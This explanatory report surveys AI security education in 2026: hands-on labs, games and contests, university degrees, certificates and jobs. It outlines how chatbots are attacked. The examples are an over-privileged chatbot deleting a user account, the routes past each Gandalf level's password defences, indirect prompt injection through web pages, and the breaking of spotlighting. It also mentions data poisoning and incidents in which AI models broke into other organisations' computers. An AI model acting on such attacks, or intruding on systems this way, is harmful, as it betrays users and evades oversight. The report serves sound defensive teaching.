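The first lab is set in an online shop with a support chatbot, and the learner has to delete the account of a customer called carlos. In *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* (2025), the learner starts by asking the chatbot what it can do. It lists three functions: requesting a password reset, looking up products and running raw SQL commands on the shop's database. The SQL function is the flaw, because a support chatbot doesn't need it and any visitor can open the chat. The learner asks the chatbot to look through the table of users and then to delete carlos. Plain requests are enough, because the developer gave the chatbot the ability to run these commands.

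The lesson that accompanies the labs, PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, advises developers to treat every function a model can call as open to the public. It says the software behind each function should check who is asking, and developers should not rely on prompt instructions to stop an attacker. The shop's developer could remove the SQL function or replace it with narrow ones that affect only the logged-in customer. An application security engineer would give the same advice. PortSwigger compares these attacks to server-side request forgery, the flaw Microsoft's red team found in a video-processing system. But learners complete the lab by deleting the account and never have to make the repair.

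The lesson mistakenly calls data poisoning a type of indirect prompt injection, which could mislead a beginner. Injected text normally affects a model only while it is in the prompt, whereas poisoned text has already changed the model's weights.

The labs use a live model, so an approach that works for one learner may fail for the next. PortSwigger's *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs* warns learners that they may have to rephrase a request or change their approach slightly. This is frustrating in an exercise, but it gives web testers early experience with a system whose answers vary.

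Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* are for security professionals and come from a course that Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Learners run the labs on their own computers and need Docker (a program for running packaged software), Python and a key to an OpenAI model on Azure. The labs are free, but using the model costs money.

Six of the 12 labs are easy, four are medium and two are hard. In two labs, the learner talks a chatbot into revealing a file of passwords, and in another two, the learner extracts a secret word from the developer's instructions. In three more, the learner plants instructions in a mock web page. The other five are jailbreaks that build up over several messages, and in four of those the learner tries to get instructions for making a weapon. The labs therefore mix security with the broader search for harmful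 output, as the DEF CON exercise of 2023 did. None covers evasion, model extraction or data poisoning.

Microsoft also offers a free ten-episode video course, released in July 2025 for security staff, machine-learning engineers and business leaders. Two episodes are introductory, four explain attacks, and three show how to automate attacks with PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing tool. Only one teaches a defence, spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to help the model distinguish it from the developer's instructions. Three months after the course came out, Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting with attacks adapted to it.

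### Games and contests

Gandalf, a browser game from the Swiss company Lakera, is easier to start than either set of labs because it requires no code or setup. The player types messages to a language model that knows a password and tries to make the model reveal it. According to Lakera, the game grew out of an internal hackathon in which one team built defences and another attacked them. ITWeb's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) put the number of players at one million in May.

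Each level adds or changes a defence. *Hacking Gandalf* (2026), a player's account from June, explains why most of them failed.

| Level | Defence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The model has no instruction to keep the password secret |
| 2 | An instruction not to reveal it | The model refuses direct requests but answers indirect ones |
| 3 | A filter that searches the answer for the password | A translation gets through |
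| 4 | A second model that reviews the answer | Several answers can each give away a part |
| 5 | A list of banned words in the player's message | The player can describe the password without using them |
| 6 | A model that judges the player's intentions | An innocent-sounding request gets through |
| 7 | All the earlier defences together | Spelling the word out works, but only some of the time |
| 8 | A stricter combination | The player found none |

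The player concludes that most of these defences look for the password as a particular string of letters, but they need to protect the information in whatever form it appears. That is a good lesson for an hour's play, and it helps explain why filters for prompt injection let some attacks through. But the game leaves out the best defence, which is not to give the model the password. PortSwigger advises developers to give a model only data that its least privileged user is allowed to see. Someone who has only played Gandalf might think that security means adding more filters.

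Lakera has since released a sequel about agents, Agent Breaker, in which players attack several mock applications at five levels of difficulty. Lakera says the techniques include tampering with an agent's memory and abusing its tools, which makes the game more like the email assistant than a chatbot with a password is. At the last level, every message must also get past Lakera's commercial filter, Lakera Guard, so the company benefits if players conclude that models are easy to fool and that its filter is hard to beat.

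HackAPrompt, a competition in writing prompts that override a model's instructions, began in 2023. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt Playground* lets anyone try the original challenges. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* announced a second competition in 2025, with more than $100,000 in prizes. One track covered jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and another covered mainly attacks on agents. Beginners can practise in the playground, but a prize contest rewards people who already know the common tricks and can find new ones.

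Security companies have continued to launch such contests. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced one in August with $100,000 in prizes, open to "anyone who can type". The announcement says the game tests defensive skills, but players spend it manipulating AI agents. In an April contest at Black Hat Asia, players had to fix flaws in an AI application as well as find and exploit them, according to SecDim's *Black Hat Asia 2026 AI Wargame Winner* (2026). SecDim teaches secure coding, where exercises normally include repairing the program.

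### Guides, and courses from AI safety

Written guides cover defence much better. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide that the security engineer Rob van der Veer started in 2022, is organised by threat and lists controls for each one. It covers attacks on a model in use, attacks during development such as data poisoning, and conventional attacks on the software that runs the model. It is useful to a developer or security engineer who needs to protect a system against a particular threat. At more than 200 pages, it works better as a reference than as a first course, and it has no practice system to break or repair.

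University teachers also publish material that anyone can use. Notes from Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles introduce students to the security of language models through OWASP's top ten risks. The exercises are mostly reading and writing. In one, which requires little technical knowledge, students read an article on AI risks and summarise each risk and its remedy in a table.

Courses from the AI safety community start from machine learning. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free course of lectures, readings and programming assignments for people who already know deep learning. Students learn both how adversarial examples work and how to train models to resist them, as well as how to detect backdoors. The course includes little on web applications or access control.

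ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for AI safety research, publishes its exercises online. They require good Python and some university mathematics. Learners build a small language model, examine how it works internally and design tests of larger models, including tests that use another model as a grader. Few security labs teach this kind of testing. A penetration tester could learn it from ARENA, but would first have to spend weeks on the mathematics and programming.

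### Two degrees at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon offers two master's programmes in AI security through the same institute: a degree in AI engineering with a specialisation in information security, and a degree in information security with an optional Secure AI concentration. Although the first is nominally for AI engineers and the second for security specialists, their required courses are similar.

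| Course | AI engineering degree | Secure AI concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Deep Learning | Required | Required |
| Systems and Tool Chains for AI Engineering | Required | Required |
| Trustworthy and Ethical AI Engineering | Required | Required |
| Introduction to Machine Learning with Adversaries in Mind | One of three options | Required |
| AI Applications in Information Security | Required | Required |
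| Introduction to Information Security | Required | Required |
| Networking (one of two courses) | Required | Required |
| Introduction to Computer Systems | Not required | Required |
| Cyber Risk Modeling | Not required | Required |
| Further graduate security courses | 12 units, the student's choice | Not part of the concentration |
| AI in Business Modeling | Required | Not required |
| Academic and Professional Development | Required | Not part of the concentration |

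For students starting in 2026–27, Carnegie Mellon University's *M.S. in Artificial Intelligence Engineering* has 105 units of core courses and 18 of electives, and most courses count for 12 units. The core includes 48 units of AI, 36 of information security, and 21 of networking, business and professional development. This division depends partly on how one classifies the courses. Judging by its title, AI Applications in Information Security, which makes up a third of the security core, is largely about using AI for security.

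The course on machine learning with adversaries is the one most clearly about AI security. In the AI engineering degree, it is one of three courses that meet a machine learning requirement, and the other two are general introductions, so a student could earn a degree in AI engineering and information security without taking it. The course on trustworthy AI may cover some attacks, but its title suggests a much wider subject.

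Security students who choose Carnegie Mellon University's *Secure AI Concentration* have to take the adversarial course. Of the concentration's nine required courses, three are about building AI, two combine AI with security, two cover security and risk in general, and two cover computer systems and networks. These fill all 48 units of electives in the standard version of the degree, leaving no room for others. The wider degree adds more security, so this is the better choice for someone who wants to defend AI systems. An engineer who mainly wants to build them would get more machine learning and more freedom to choose courses from the other programme.

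*Explore graduate cybersecurity and privacy programs at Carnegie Mellon University* (2026), from the university's security institute, CyLab, recommends the AI engineering degree to people interested in the intersection of AI and cybersecurity. It says students learn both how AI can strengthen defences and what risks it introduces. Applicants interested only in the risks should check which courses they would take.

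### Why colleges are adding courses

Programmes like these are multiplying. *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, October 2026) reports new classes, degrees and certificates across the United States. Students are increasingly interested in AI safety, and colleges expect businesses and governments to need people who can protect powerful AI systems. The incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers added to the pressure on colleges to offer this training.

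The US government has also given universities a financial reason to add AI to their cybersecurity courses. Its CyberCorps scholarships pay students' tuition in return for government service, and the Trump administration has changed the scheme to include AI-focused training. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the change because it encourages universities to update their courses. The think tank also wants the government to provide shared teaching materials for small departments, which may not have anyone who can teach both AI and cybersecurity. However, "AI-focused training" can include using AI to defend networks, so the money may not lead to more courses on protecting AI.

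A separate initiative by the National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation distinguishes between protecting AI systems and using AI in cybersecurity. It sets out what students should know in a programme of study for each, called SecureAI and AICyber respectively. SecureAI's four parts cover the basics of cybersecurity, the basics of AI, attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and the management of AI risk. To have a programme validated, a college must show which course teaches each topic and what work students produce.

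The Illinois Institute of Technology built a four-course concentration to meet these requirements. *Designing SecureAI Curriculum for National Security Needs* (2026) describes it and argues that AI security is a distinct subject that a single elective cannot cover. Students write threat models, design secure AI systems and analyse risks. The paper explains how the courses match the requirements but does not measure what students learned or whether they found jobs. Its evidence that the programme is needed is mainly the general shortage of cybersecurity staff, which does not show how many AI security specialists employers want.

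Other universities offer less. University College Dublin's *AI Security* is a 12-week online module that teaches attack and defence and costs €1,369. The University of Chicago will start a master's degree in applied AI in autumn 2027, with four core courses and five electives. According to *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026), one core course covers AI security, safety and governance together. Security will therefore be only part of one course in nine, although these students are likely to build systems that others have to defend.

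By November 2026, AI security was still less common in universities than either ordinary cybersecurity or general AI education. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) partly supports both sides of the dispute about whether AI security is a separate discipline. Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are old, so the basics that colleges already teach are still valuable, but AI also raises problems that need their own curriculum. Carnegie Mellon's concentration takes roughly this approach, adding AI courses to an existing security degree.

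### AI security for children

*AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a six-part framework for schools. The parts cover when pupils may use AI, how to protect personal data, how to recognise manipulation, how far to trust an answer, how attacks on models work, and how to use AI with confidence and judgement. Each part has three levels (novice, apprentice and practitioner), and the highest level has separate versions for teachers and administrators. Only the part on attacks is clearly AI security in the narrow sense. Most of the others would fit in a general course on using AI sensibly.

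NIST added AI security to its NICE framework in 2024. Yocam and colleagues argue that existing cybersecurity frameworks do not cover AI threats, but they cite the 2020 edition of NICE, which did not. Very little material on AI security exists for children, as they say. They also point to a lack of guidance in schools. Only 34.5% of teachers in a national US survey said their school had a policy on AI.

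NeuralFortify is a website for grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14), built to show that the framework can work. It runs small but real models in the browser. In one module, pupils alter images to fool a classifier, then copy a model by querying it until their copy agrees with it 80% of the time. Next they add a defence and face a second attack adapted to that defence. This sequence covers evasion, model extraction and the main lesson of *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is more than most of the free labs for adults cover.

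A second module teaches pupils that every filter makes mistakes. They reword a scam message until it gets past a filter, then decide how suspicious a message must look for the filter to block it. Yocam and colleagues tested a similar filter on 1,673 messages. A strict setting raised 15 false alarms and missed 18 scams, while a lenient one raised two false alarms and missed 36 scams. Pupils have to weigh these two kinds of error and defend their choice, as someone who runs a company's spam filter does.

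Yocam and colleagues have not yet studied any learners, and they present the site only to show that such a platform can be built. A child who enjoys fooling a classifier may not remember the lesson about defences. Trials with pupils would show whether the three levels describe how children progress.

### What most courses leave out

The free exercises cover much the same attacks: extracting a secret from a chatbot, getting round its refusals and hiding instructions in a web page.

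| Training | What learners attack | What learners build or repair |
|---|---|---|
| PortSwigger's four labs | A shop's chatbot and the tools it can call | Nothing |
| Microsoft's 12 labs | Chatbots with secrets or content rules | Nothing |
| Gandalf | A chatbot with a password | Nothing |
| HackAPrompt 2.0 | Content rules and AI agents | Nothing |
| SecDim's contest | An AI application | A fix for the application |
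| NeuralFortify | An image classifier and a scam filter | Defences for the classifier and a threshold for the filter |

Attacks are easier than defenses to turn into exercises. A website can automatically check whether a player has found a password, but checking that a design will resist attacks nobody has tried yet is much harder. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to show how easily an unprotected model fails. Even larger collections favor attacks. PentesterLab's *AI Security* has 56 exercises for penetration testers, covering attacks through audio and PDF files, poisoned document stores, and model files that run an attacker's code. Its stated aim is to teach people to find and exploit flaws.

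Training-data security is the largest gap. PentesterLab's exercises on poisoned document stores cover text that an application retrieves while running, so the developer can delete the bad document. Planting a backdoor in a model requires a training run, which a browser lab cannot easily provide for a large model, but a small classifier would be enough to teach the basic idea. Learners could train one on a dataset with a few poisoned examples, then try to find those examples without knowing the trigger. This would give them some sense of why Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would be so hard to find.

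Public training teaches secure design more through reading than through exercises. PortSwigger explains how to restrict a model's tools, and the OWASP AI Exchange lists many more controls, but a reader can agree with this advice and still build an assistant with too much access. Learners could practice by securing a working email assistant while keeping it useful. The test would count both how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the assistant still completes, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with CaMeL.

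Training in incident response is harder to find, and none of the free labs or games has the learner investigate an attack that has already happened. Under the rules for SecureAI programmes, students should produce incident response work, including plans for services that use AI. For the email assistant, an investigator would have to find out which message contained the hidden instructions, what data the assistant sent and to whom, and whether the same message is in other inboxes. That requires logs of everything in the prompt, including the documents that the search added, and a company must start keeping them before an attack.

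### How quickly the material dates

Published attack prompts go out of date first. The player in *Hacking Gandalf* looked up other people's solutions to level 8 and found that none still worked. Lakera may have blocked them, or a change of model may have made them useless. Memorising prompts from an old walkthrough therefore teaches little that is still useful, although the reasons those prompts worked may still apply.

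Vendors also retire the models that labs use. The instructions for Microsoft's labs give gpt-4o as the example model, but Microsoft scheduled it to retire from Azure on 1 October 2026. The suggested replacement, gpt-5.1, is scheduled to retire in May 2027, and gpt-5.2's retirement date, 12 December 2026, is only a year after its release. Learners can connect the labs to a newer model, but it may resist attacks that gpt-4o did not, so an easy lab could become a hard one. Someone has to retest the solutions each time the model changes, and a free project may not have anyone to do it.

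Risk lists change more slowly. After OWASP's August 2026 update, a course built on the 2025 list needs new numbering and some new content, but prompt injection is still at the top. Lessons about the software around the model last longest. In PortSwigger's first lab, the right fix would be to remove the support chatbot's access to raw SQL, whichever model the shop used.

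## What do the AI security certificates test?

A certificate gives a candidate more to show an employer than a few free labs do, because the issuer publishes an outline, sets an exam and vouches for the people who pass. Several issuers have launched AI security certificates since 2025, but the exams test quite different skills. One is mainly about managing risk, another gives candidates 24 hours to break into a system, and a third gives almost a quarter of its marks to using AI as a security tool.

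CompTIA launched the most general exam, SecAI+, in February 2026. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, offers Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM). Candidates must already hold ISACA's management certificate, the CISM, or ISC2's certificate for experienced security professionals, the CISSP. GIAC, a certification body affiliated with the training company SANS, has one exam in securing AI applications (GAIPS) and another in attacking them (GAIPT). OffSec, known for practical exams in penetration testing, certifies AI red teamers (OSAI). ISC2 plans to launch an AI security certificate in early 2027.

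| Certificate | Intended for | Entry requirement | Exam | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Security staff with some experience | None, but CompTIA recommends 3–4 years in IT and about two in security | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some of them practical tasks | 40% securing AI, 24% using AI for security, 19% governance, 17% basic concepts |
| ISACA AAISM | Security managers | Active CISM or CISSP | 90 multiple-choice questions | 38% technologies and controls, 31% governance, 31% risk |
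| GIAC GAIPS | AI engineers, developers, security engineers and auditors | None | Multiple-choice questions and lab tasks | Mostly securing AI applications (no percentages given) |
| GIAC GAIPT | Penetration testers, and AI engineers who want an attacker's view | Purchase of a course, until February 2027 | Includes lab tasks | Attacking AI applications (no percentages given) |
| OffSec OSAI | Experienced security staff, and AI professionals moving into attack work | None, but OffSec expects solid security basics | 24-hour break-in and a written report | 75 points for AI targets, 25 for ordinary ones |
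| ISC2 (planned) | Security and AI professionals | Four years' experience, or one of six ISC2 credentials | Pilot in December 2026 | Five domains mainly on securing AI, one on governance |

### What the outlines cover

In the 40% of SecAI+ that covers securing AI, CompTIA (2025) expects candidates to use threat lists such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, choose access controls and encryption, monitor prompts, and identify the type of attack from evidence. An application security engineer would already know much of this. The outline names 21 kinds of attack or failure, including prompt injection, poisoning and model theft, as well as hallucinations and overreliance on a model, which don't require an attacker. If CompTIA divides its questions by the published percentages, at most 24 can be about securing AI, which is little more than one for each kind of attack or failure.

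The 24% of the exam on AI for security covers using AI for tasks such as scanning code, summarising documents and managing incident tickets, as well as how attackers use deepfakes. CompTIA sets a single pass mark for the whole exam, so good answers here can make up for weak ones on protecting a model. A pass therefore gives employers only limited evidence that someone can secure an AI product.

AAISM is an exam for managers. ISACA lists 22 tasks, which include writing policies, assessing risks, checking suppliers, planning for incidents and running awareness training. A few are more technical, such as designing a security architecture for AI, but a manager could do most of the tasks without attacking a model or writing code. ISACA says it restricts the certificate to CISM and CISSP holders because it wants to add "AI-centric domain expertise" to the practices those credentials already cover.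 NIST's guidance for organisations similarly extends existing security standards to AI.

GIAC's two certificates are closer to AI security in the narrow sense. GAIPS covers how developers adapt models, connect them to tools and run them in production. According to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, the trial exam lasted two hours, was open book and followed the content of a SANS course. GIAC recommends the exam to both AI engineers and application security engineers, who would have very different gaps in their knowledge.

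GIAC lists seven objectives for GAIPT, including direct and indirect prompt injection, reconnaissance, attacks on agents, and familiarity with common alignment problems. It doesn't mention poisoned training data or model extraction in any of them, so the certificate seems to have the same gap as most of the free labs.

### A break-in with two kinds of target

OffSec's exam simulates an attack on a company that uses AI. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a network of ten machines and another 24 to submit a report. Two machines have no flaws and are there for realism. Six others form two chains, each starting from a machine that anyone on the internet can reach. Both chains lead to the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the network. The last is a standalone machine with an AI flaw.

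A machine with an AI flaw is worth 15 points and one with an ordinary flaw is worth 10. The domain controller is worth 5. Because the total is 100, the number of AI targets in the two chains, a, must satisfy

15a + 10(6 − a) + 15 + 5 = 100

which gives a = 4. AI targets therefore account for 75 points and ordinary ones for 25, and the pass mark is also 75. Someone who could exploit only ordinary flaws would fail badly. Someone who could exploit only AI flaws would need a perfect score on them, and might never reach some of them if the way in led through an ordinary machine. Sinha and colleagues wanted red teams to combine the two skills, and this exam rewards people who have both.

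OffSec's exam also rewards skill at using AI tools, which has little to do with protecting AI. OffSec encourages candidates to use these tools at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely challenging. This is realistic because working testers use them too, but an employer cannot tell how much of the attack the candidate understood and how much the tool did.

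### ISC2's planned certificate

ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) announced the new certificate in July. As is usual for a professional exam, ISC2 began with a job task analysis, in which practitioners report what they do at work and which tasks matter most. Poireault reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026) that 10,000 professionals worldwide took part in the surveys.

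A survey that large makes it harder for a few experts to fill the exam with their own interests. But the respondents were volunteers, so they may care more about AI security than most of their colleagues. A survey of current work can also miss work that people ought to be doing. If hardly anyone checks training data for backdoors, respondents may rate the task as unimportant, and the exam will give people little reason to learn it. ISC2 also started out describing AI security as if it were an extension of existing work. Its announcement said the process would examine how professionals apply "established security principles" to AI.

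The pilot exam covers six domains:

- the basics of AI and of securing it
- governance, including ethics, risk and legal compliance
- protection of models and data, including personal data
- architecture and engineering, including control over which people and programs have access
- day-to-day operations and the response to incidents
- threats and testing, and the management of a system from development to retirement.

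Only one of these domains is mainly about governance, and none is devoted to using AI for security, so ISC2 defines the subject more narrowly than CompTIA does. One domain includes incident response, which the free labs leave out. The domains on architecture and operations cover work similar to ordinary security jobs, while those on model security and testing can test more knowledge that an application security engineer would lack.

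ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers to take a trial version of its AI security certificate in December 2026. If the trial goes well, the certificate will go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January. It had no name as of late October.

### Who can skip the experience requirement

Candidates for the ISC2 certificate need four years of paid, full-time work in cybersecurity or AI, including at least two in cybersecurity. They also need a year's experience in two or more of the six domains. Anyone with an active CISSP is exempt from the whole requirement, as are holders of ISC2's CSSLP (software security), the CCSP (cloud security), or any of three senior credentials in security architecture, engineering and management.

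An application security specialist with a CSSLP could therefore earn the AI certificate by passing the exam, without ever having worked on an AI system. A machine-learning engineer with ten years of experience building models but none in security would not qualify. ISC2 is in effect treating software security experience as sufficient preparation and the AI part as something people can study for, which is close to the view that AI security is application security plus some new knowledge. In Abbott's terms, the established profession gets easier access to the new jurisdiction than the people who build the technology do.

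A CISSP replaces the experience requirement for ISC2's AI and cloud certificates, but not for its most advanced certificates. ISC2 (2025) describes those as a next step for CISSP holders, who still need two years' experience in the specialism itself. ISC2 thus treats AI security, like cloud security, as a new technology that experienced staff can learn about, while it expects people to have practised security architecture before they are certified in it.

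ISC2 may also simply have needed candidates. Few people had years of experience in AI security by 2026, so a strict requirement would have left hardly any who qualified. ISC2's more than 265,000 certified members and associates are also its most obvious customers. The waiver is better evidence of whom ISC2 is willing to certify than of how much an application security specialist would have to learn.

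### Both a specialism and common knowledge

ISC2 is also adding AI to its existing exams. In April it published guidance covering all nine (ISC2, 2026), and wrote of the CISSP that it does not want to treat AI as "a siloed topic". In September it extended the guidance on its entry-level certificate, whose candidates must now know some AI in all five domains (ISC2, 2026).

Donna Butterbaugh and Thomas Jackson, two managers responsible for the exams, told ISC2 (2026) that the existing exams give everyone a common base, while the new certificate is a way to explore whether some people need deeper knowledge. They said that "both are essential."

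It is harder to tell what the specialists will know that the others do not. In *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*, Dubie (2026) quotes Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, on the gaps in security teams' knowledge. Marks mentions prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct information about its training data. The April guidance for the CSSLP already includes all three. The new exam must therefore cover them in more depth to justify a separate certificate, and a list of domains cannot show whether it does.

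The guidance also shows how adding a new subject to an old exam can go wrong. For the CSSLP, it recommends "rigorous sanitization of all inputs sent to LLMs" so that software can recognise and block malicious text. No filter does this reliably, and David C of the NCSC warned against expecting one to. Other parts of the guidance are better, such as the advice to limit what agents may do on their own and to test for outputs that vary, but someone who remembers only the filter would be badly prepared. The guidance is an overview, so the exam questions themselves may be more careful.

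SANS Institute goes further in treating AI security as a subject shared between disciplines. It writes that AI security "cuts across other disciplines", and lists each of its six AI certificates under another subject as well. Yet when it announced its new AI certificates in October 2025, it called them "a new category". Its definition of AI security is also broad. One of the six certificates is for people who automate security work with AI, and an earlier GIAC certificate, announced in 2023, covers machine learning for security staff (SANS Institute, 2023). AI for security cuts across disciplines because the AI becomes part of existing security work, as when a model is used for intrusion detection. The claim is less obvious for protecting AI systems, though GAIPS would fit reasonably well under application security and GAIPT under penetration testing.

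### Multiple choice and practical exams

A multiple-choice exam can cover far more topics than a practical one. SecAI+ can test stolen models, access rules, European law and poisoned data in an hour, while OffSec's candidates spend a whole day on eight scored machines. Some knowledge is also hard to test in a lab, such as when a company must report an incident or how to judge a supplier that will not reveal its training data.

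Asking many small questions also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a candidate could deal with 70% of everything an exam might include. Their score would vary with the questions that happened to come up, typically by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 60 questions, this is about 6 percentage points. With eight, it is about 16. The comparison is a little unfair to practical exams, because breaking into one machine takes many correct steps and so tells the examiner more than one answer does. But those steps depend on one another, and a candidate who gets stuck at the start of a chain may never have the chance to show what else they can do.

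A practical exam tests whether candidates can use what they know. Someone who picks "least privilege" from four options as the remedy for an email assistant with too much power may still build an assistant that can send any message to anyone. Multiple-choice questions also list the possible answers, whereas a tester facing an unfamiliar system has to decide what to try and what to do when an attempt fails. OffSec's candidates must also explain their attacks in writing, which is a large part of a professional tester's job.

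Language models make practical exams harder to grade. OffSec wants reports so complete that a competent reader could repeat each attack by copying and pasting the commands. A model may refuse a prompt that worked an hour earlier, so a good attack could fail when someone repeats it. An exam in defence would be even harder to grade, because the examiner would have to run many attacks against each candidate's system and check that the system still worked.

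GIAC's mix of questions and lab tasks is a sensible compromise, although time spent in the lab leaves less for questions in a two-hour exam. Which certificate an employer should prefer depends on the job. AAISM's format suits someone who will write policy and question suppliers, while OffSec's suits someone clients will hire to break into their systems.

### Do the certificates measure skill?

In a statement quoted by Poireault, Marks said ISC2's pilot would provide evidence on whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". With 3,000 candidates, ISC2 can identify questions that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones, or that people from one region find unusually hard. It can also check whether two halves of the exam rank people in roughly the same order. These checks can show that an exam measures something consistently, but it could be measuring general security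 knowledge or skill at taking exams.

To find out whether a certificate indicates skill, someone would have to compare holders with people of similar background and experience who don't have it, perhaps by asking both groups to secure the same AI assistant. Experience matters because everyone who earns AAISM already holds a CISM or CISSP, and might do well at protecting AI even without studying for AAISM.

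Issuers have made strong claims without evidence of this kind. In the October 2025 announcement, Jeremy Rabson of SANS said the new certificates would show that people "can actually secure" AI, though GAIPS did not go on general sale until the following July. ISACA argues that learning on the job is too fragmented, because someone who protects a bank's fraud detector may learn little about the risks of a chatbot. That is a good argument for structured study, but a free guide such as the OWASP AI Exchange can also provide it. ISACA also cites figures on how many organisations have had AI security incidents, which suggest that companies need the skills but don't measure whether certificate holders have them.

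All the issuers would benefit if employers began to expect these certificates. Practical DevSecOps, a training company that competes with them, puts the AAISM exam at $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, plus a $50 application fee, and GAIPS at nearly $1,000 without a course. OffSec's *AI-300*, the course that leads to its exam, starts at $1,749. ISACA also sells a review course, a manual, a workshop and a bank of practice questions (*How do I become AAISM certified?*). ISC2 (2026) launched an AI Security Academy three weeks after opening its pilot. ISC2 is a non-profit, but it still depends on exam and training fees.

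It is too early to know how much the certificates help people get hired. By December 2026, SecAI+ was less than ten months old and OffSec's exam was just over eight months old, so few employers can have seen enough holders at work to judge either. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that employers often treat ISC2's existing certificates as a proxy for knowledge and experience, so its new AI security certificate may benefit from the CISSP's reputation. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, told Axios that members and employers kept asking for a certificate in AI security, which shows demand for one. Axios has also reported that employers warn job seekers against collecting an "alphabet soup" of certificates.

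## What jobs exist in AI security, and how do people reach them?

Employers advertise AI security jobs, but far fewer than some training companies have suggested. Much of the work goes to people who already have a security job and take on AI as part of it. A newcomer who searches only for job titles containing "AI security" will miss most of the available work.

### Ten jobs, four with new titles

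In autumn 2026, SANS Institute (2026) published a free guide to ten AI cybersecurity jobs. SANS screened 10,643 postings in September from employers' career sites and the public pages of their applicant-tracking software. For every employer named in the guide, someone at SANS read the posting and confirmed that it was open.

Employers already use titles for four of the ten jobs. In broad terms, they are:

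- AI/ML security engineer, who protects models and the software around them
- AI red team engineer, who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses
- AI security architect, who designs the controls that a company's AI systems share
- AI governance and security risk lead, who sets rules for using AI and checks that people follow them.

Five more are existing security jobs that now include AI duties. SANS mentions penetration testers, incident responders and analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems for signs of attack. The tenth is work that companies need but have not yet given a job title.

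*AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reports that SANS found "hundreds" of openings for AI security specialists. If all of these came from the postings SANS screened, they made up less than a tenth of those postings. Some of the jobs involve using AI for security, by running AI agents in a security operations center (SOC), so the number of openings for protecting AI is smaller.

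SANS had given much higher figures earlier in the year. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, counted more than 2,500 active postings in March for AI/ML security engineers alone, according to Intelligent CISO. A change of method is a more likely explanation for the lower September figure than a fall in demand. Job site searches can return the same vacancy several times and include adverts that only mention the search terms. The lower figure is also more believable because SANS sells courses in the subject and would benefit more from a higher one.

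The guide still serves as advertising, matching every job to a SANS course and a certificate from SANS's affiliate GIAC. One page shows readers what their current job is turning into and which courses lead there. The conclusion that most AI security work resembles existing jobs suits SANS, whose customers mostly hold those jobs, though other evidence also supports it.

### What SANS predicted in 2025

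SANS Institute published an earlier list of ten jobs in July 2025, with labels such as "high demand". Lee based it on conference talks, expert discussions, course development and comments from the SANS community, and did not mention job postings. Six of the ten jobs mainly involved using AI for security. Three were "orchestrators", who would direct groups of AI agents in defending networks, testing them or responding to break-ins.

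| Title in use in 2026 | Closest job on the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| AI/ML security engineer | Same title, but the work was building AI tools for defence |
| AI governance and security risk lead | AI governance lead |
| AI red team engineer | AI offensive orchestrator, whose agents would attack a company's code and networks |
| AI security architect | AI security specialist, who would assess AI projects for risk |

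Only the first two are close matches by name, and the engineer's work had been described as something else. Lee was right that people would direct AI agents in security work, but employers have mostly added this to existing jobs.

Forecasts of new jobs were no more reliable when they included salaries. In ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*, SANS put the salary of an "AI Identity Deepfake Defense Specialist" at $130,000 to $175,000 and pointed to adverts for the job. In October, however, Geller described deepfake defence roles as "on the horizon". Someone who trained for the job in the spring could have found few openings in the autumn.

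### Why counts of AI skills are not counts of AI security jobs

In the G7 countries, 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to Cisco's *Spotlight report* (2026). The figures were published by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed.

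These percentages come from Indeed's keyword searches of job postings, so an advert for an analyst who will use AI to sort security alerts counts the same as one for an engineer who will stop strangers' emails from controlling an AI assistant. The analyst's kind of work seems to be much more common. Cisco lists 13 new skills for SOC analysts, and only one, recognising and responding to prompt injection, is clearly about attacks on AI. Most of the others involve working with AI agents and checking what they produce.

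Some of the postings do involve protecting AI. Among those that mention agents, 42% ask for model security and 27% for AI red teaming. But these percentages can't be used to work out the size of the AI security profession, because Cisco does not give the number of postings behind them, and one posting can ask for both skills, perhaps as a small part of a general job.

Cisco comes closest to a usable count with the "AI forensics expert", who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm. It found 197 forensics postings that asked for AI skills across all seven countries in the year to March 2026, but some of those employers may have wanted an investigator who uses AI on ordinary cases.

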